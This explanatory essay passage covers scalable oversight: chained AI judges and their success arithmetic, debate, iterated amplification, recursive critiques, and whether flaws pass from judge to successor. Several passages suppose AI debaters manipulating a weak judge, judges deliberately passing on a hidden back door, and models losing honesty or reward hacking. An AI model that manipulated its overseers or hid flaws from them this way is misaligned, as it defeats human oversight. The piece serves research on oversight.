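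Debate doesn't suit this scheme well, because the line for debaters was nearly flat. A judge finds slightly stronger debaters almost as hard to judge as much stronger ones. If the line were completely flat, dividing the gap would not help, because Sam's first ruling would be no easier and the later rulings could only add failures. Engels and colleagues report that the best number of steps in debate does grow with the gap, so their fitted line must rise a little. But if each ruling had a 51.7% chance of being right however small the step, two in a row would both be right 27% of the time, and ten in a row about once in 700 attempts.

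### Ten steps at 95%

If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

Engels and colleagues also express the result as a half-life. If a company repeats its whole oversight process once a year, with a 5% risk each time of permanently losing control, the chance that it is still in control falls to 50% after about 13.5 years. The company can lengthen this half-life by making each process safer or by repeating it less often.

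The 95% in this calculation is the chance that a step succeeds, meaning that the new generation is trustworthy enough to judge the next one, and should not be confused with judge accuracy. A step's success depends on thousands of verdicts and on whether the mistakes among them are random or systematic. The four games measure only single contests, so using their results to estimate a generation's chance of success requires an extra assumption.

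Showing that a step is 99.5% reliable would also be very hard. A company would need about 600 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it, and each trial would mean training a new generation.

The multiplication is also valid only if the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues caution that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors build up or fade.

The 60% can be too pessimistic if the judges share weaknesses. Judges that all descend from the same model may all succeed or all fail. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the model family has no serious blind spot, in which case all ten steps work, and a 5% chance that it has one, in which case every step fails. Each step still has a 95% chance of working, but so does the whole chain. In the bad case, however, no judge in the chain would notice the failure, because each would approve the errors the previous judge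 had missed.

Accumulating errors, by contrast, make the chain less likely to succeed. Each generation might be good enough to pass but slightly worse at judging than its teacher. If the success rate drops by one point per step, from 95% at the first to 86% at the tenth, the whole chain succeeds only 37% of the time. People can also check the early steps far better than the late ones, so the success rates they measure will probably come from the early, easier steps. However, the formula treats every failure as final, while a company that discovers a bad generation in time can retrain it.

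### Strengthening the judge

The judge at each step doesn't have to work alone. In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, in which the judge gets help from fast copies of itself. With Sam in the main role, the version that *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes goes like this:

1. The company trains a model to answer questions as Sam would. The model is slightly less capable than Sam, but thousands of times faster.
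2. Sam uses the model as a team of assistants. He splits a hard question into easier ones, passes them to many copies, and combines the answers. Together they can answer questions that are too hard for Sam.
3. The company trains a new model to imitate the whole team. It loses a little of the team's ability but answers in moments.
4. Sam gets the new model as his assistant, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.

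Step 2 is called amplification, and steps 1 and 3 are called distillation. The model keeps improving as long as each amplification adds more ability than the next distillation loses, even though Sam never gets smarter.

This helps a great deal when the judge lacks time. Assistants that do exactly what Sam does, but 10,000 times faster, could get through his two years of booking requests in under two hours. Sam could then settle the dispute over unsold seats without Ruth or Karl.

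Other questions don't divide so neatly. Iterated amplification depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break any hard question into easier ones whose answers settle it. Sam also has to find the right way to break up the question. If he can't do this at one level of difficulty, progress may stop there, however capable his assistants are. Debate is easier for him because the debaters propose how to divide the question, and he only has to check whether the division makes sense.

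The scheme also requires distillation to preserve honesty, and the guide does not assume that imitation ensures this. A model can copy the team's answers closely in training and still behave differently on new questions. Amplification also does not correct a mistake that Sam would make at any speed, because ten thousand assistants who reason like Sam will all trust the same official-looking comment.

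In an online discussion, a supporter of handing safety research over to AI systems used iterated amplification to illustrate how safety could survive several handovers, provided that the models were not badly misaligned to begin with. They didn't expect it to be efficient. They expected developers to train smarter-than-human agents mostly on automatically generated tasks with known answers, then add a little scalable oversight at the end. The weak judge would then influence only a small part of training, though that part might determine how the agent behaves when nobody can check its answers.

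Recursive self-critiquing, proposed in 2025, is meant to make the judge's task easier instead of making the judge stronger. Karl writes a critique of Ruth's code, another agent writes a critique of Karl's critique, and so on, until the judge rules on the last critique. The method depends on critiques being easier to assess than to write, just as answers are often easier to check than to find, and on this remaining true at each further level. Sam may not know whether the booking function is safe, but he might be able to tell whether Karl's objection quotes a line that isn't in the code.

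However, what Sam learns from this may not settle the original question. If the last critique correctly shows that Karl misquoted the code, Karl's objection fails, but Ruth's function could still have a bug that Karl never mentioned. The extra levels help only if each one still addresses the point that the answer depends on.

### Ruling on ideas the judge doesn't have

More time and more assistants may be useless if the judge lacks the concepts the argument uses. A critic and a defender of debate argued about this online, using the example of an inventor who presents a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You have to argue against the inventor in front of your boss, who knows no physics. Your boss doesn't understand when you say that perpetual-motion machines are impossible, but is impressed when the inventor plugs something into the box and it runs.

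The critic added that the boss couldn't settle the matter by looking at examples, because he wouldn't know which examples count. If the boss offered to check whether other machines run forever, the inventor could point to the sun and the stars, which have shone for as long as anyone can remember.

The defender thought you had several good replies. You could say that the demonstration shows only that the box can produce some electricity, which is a long way from producing it forever. You could also break your claim into parts:

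- Energy can change form, but nobody can create or destroy it.
- Electricity is a form of energy.
- The box has no endless source of energy.
- If these three claims are true, the box can't produce electricity forever.

The inventor has to dispute one of them, and the debate continues on that one alone. If he disputes the conservation of energy, you can divide it further, into claims about how often scientists have tested it and what they found. In the end your boss rules on something concrete, without ever having to understand why perpetual motion is impossible. The defender considered this the main attraction of debate.

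The critic replied that no practical number of experiments leads to such a general conclusion unless the judge already understands ideas such as potential energy and entropy. Without them, he would have to examine every kind of machine separately. He might also ask what energy is and not understand any explanation. The critic also pointed out that the first claim isn't strictly correct, since mass can turn into energy.

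The defender added that both sides in AI debate are copies of the same model, so you should know whatever trick the inventor is using and can explain it. The defender also said that you could cross-examine the inventor, with a penalty for contradictions that would count against him if a copy of him admits in another setting that perpetual motion is impossible. The critic doubted that anyone could define this penalty well, because an argument has many parts and it's unclear how much a contradiction in each should count.

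The defender also accepted some limits. Cross-examination achieves nothing if the inventor sincerely believes in his box, but the defender saw this as outside the task of debate, which is to get the best answer that the AI's knowledge allows. Breaking the claim into parts could also run into the problem of obfuscated arguments, where you know from theory that the box can't work but can't find the inventor's particular mistake.

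The defender conceded that debate can work across any gap only if the judge could in principle grasp any concept, given unlimited time and explanation. The defender didn't expect real gaps to be large enough to break this condition, partly because developers could use bootstrapping to keep them small. The critic answered that such gaps already exist between people, and estimated that one appears roughly every 35 IQ points. But people rarely get unlimited time to explain, as the defender noted, and they usually want the other person to understand, which takes longer than getting a single step checked.

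Both sides have a reasonable argument, because judges use concepts in different ways. A judge can sometimes treat a concept as a label, as in the earlier example about left adjoints, where he only had to see whether one statement followed from others. This is partly true of the defender's four claims, since your boss can accept that the conclusion follows from the first three without knowing any physics. But he has to understand the concept to decide what counts as evidence. To dismiss the example of the sun, he has to see that a thing can shine for billions of years and still be using up its fuel.

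Unlimited time for explanation also means an unlimited budget for the judge, which defeats much of the purpose of using a cheap, weak one. It also gives the debaters another way to manipulate the judge. If Sam learns about database locks from Ruth and Karl, his teachers gain or lose by what he comes to believe. Ruth could teach him an account of locks that is accurate in most cases but misleading in the case in dispute.

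Another participant suggested keeping the gaps small by adding noise to a strong model's internal signals, which makes it less capable. Developers could vary the amount of noise to produce as many intermediate levels as they like. The critic doubted that this would give smooth steps, because a small change inside a model can change some of its abilities abruptly. If the critic is right, the company could divide a gap of 500 general points into ten equal steps and find that nine are trivial and the tenth contains the one new concept the judge can't follow.

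### Do flaws pass from judge to successor?

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AI safety suggests bootstrapping as a natural way to obtain a safe judge. Developers use the previous generation, which they have already aligned (made to pursue what people intend), as the judge when they align a new system.

An online commenter objected to the words "already aligned", arguing that no current model is fully aligned and none will be soon. The commenter concluded that each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one that judged it, and probably less. The commenter also cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimise for it. They argued that RLHF hides problems without removing them, citing how easily models can be made to break their rules, and that amplified oversight is RLHF with extra steps.

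One of the plan's authors replied that alignment could just as well improve from one generation to the next, because a more capable model is better at finding situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on them. The author also asked which measure was supposed to lose its meaning during bootstrapping, and said that RLHF does currently work. The commenter thought their real disagreement was over this last claim.

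Both predictions could come true, depending on what share of the flaws the judges remove. Suppose a model has ten flaws and each new generation introduces two more. If the judges find and remove 40% of the inherited flaws each time, the number falls from 10 to 8, then to 6.8, and eventually settles at 5. If they remove only 10%, it rises from 10 to 11, then to 11.9, and eventually settles at 20. Bootstrapping improves alignment in the first case, but in the second it damages alignment even though the judges still catch some flaws.

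This treats all flaws as equally easy to find, and the objection is strongest for flaws that the judge and its successor share. A judge that trusts official-looking comments won't count the same habit in its successor as a flaw, so the removal rate for that habit is zero. The rate could be worse than zero if the judge wants to pass something on, such as the hidden back door that Ruth and Karl might both favour. The author's reply works best for flaws that a model would recognise as flaws if it saw them. For the rest, the chain needs outside help, such as people who audit each generation or tests with known answers.

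### How far researchers expect the chain to reach

Irving, who helped invent debate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky doubts the institutions that would have to run the chain, so a better protocol wouldn't be enough to answer him, because someone would still have to measure each step honestly and stop when a generation failed.

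Christiano is cautious too, according to Patel's (2026) summary of his position in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November 2026. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few model generations, but he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves as their progress accelerates.

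This hope depends heavily on resolving one kind of dispute. If AI systems propose a way to align their successors, other AI systems may object, and somebody less capable than both will have to decide which side is right.
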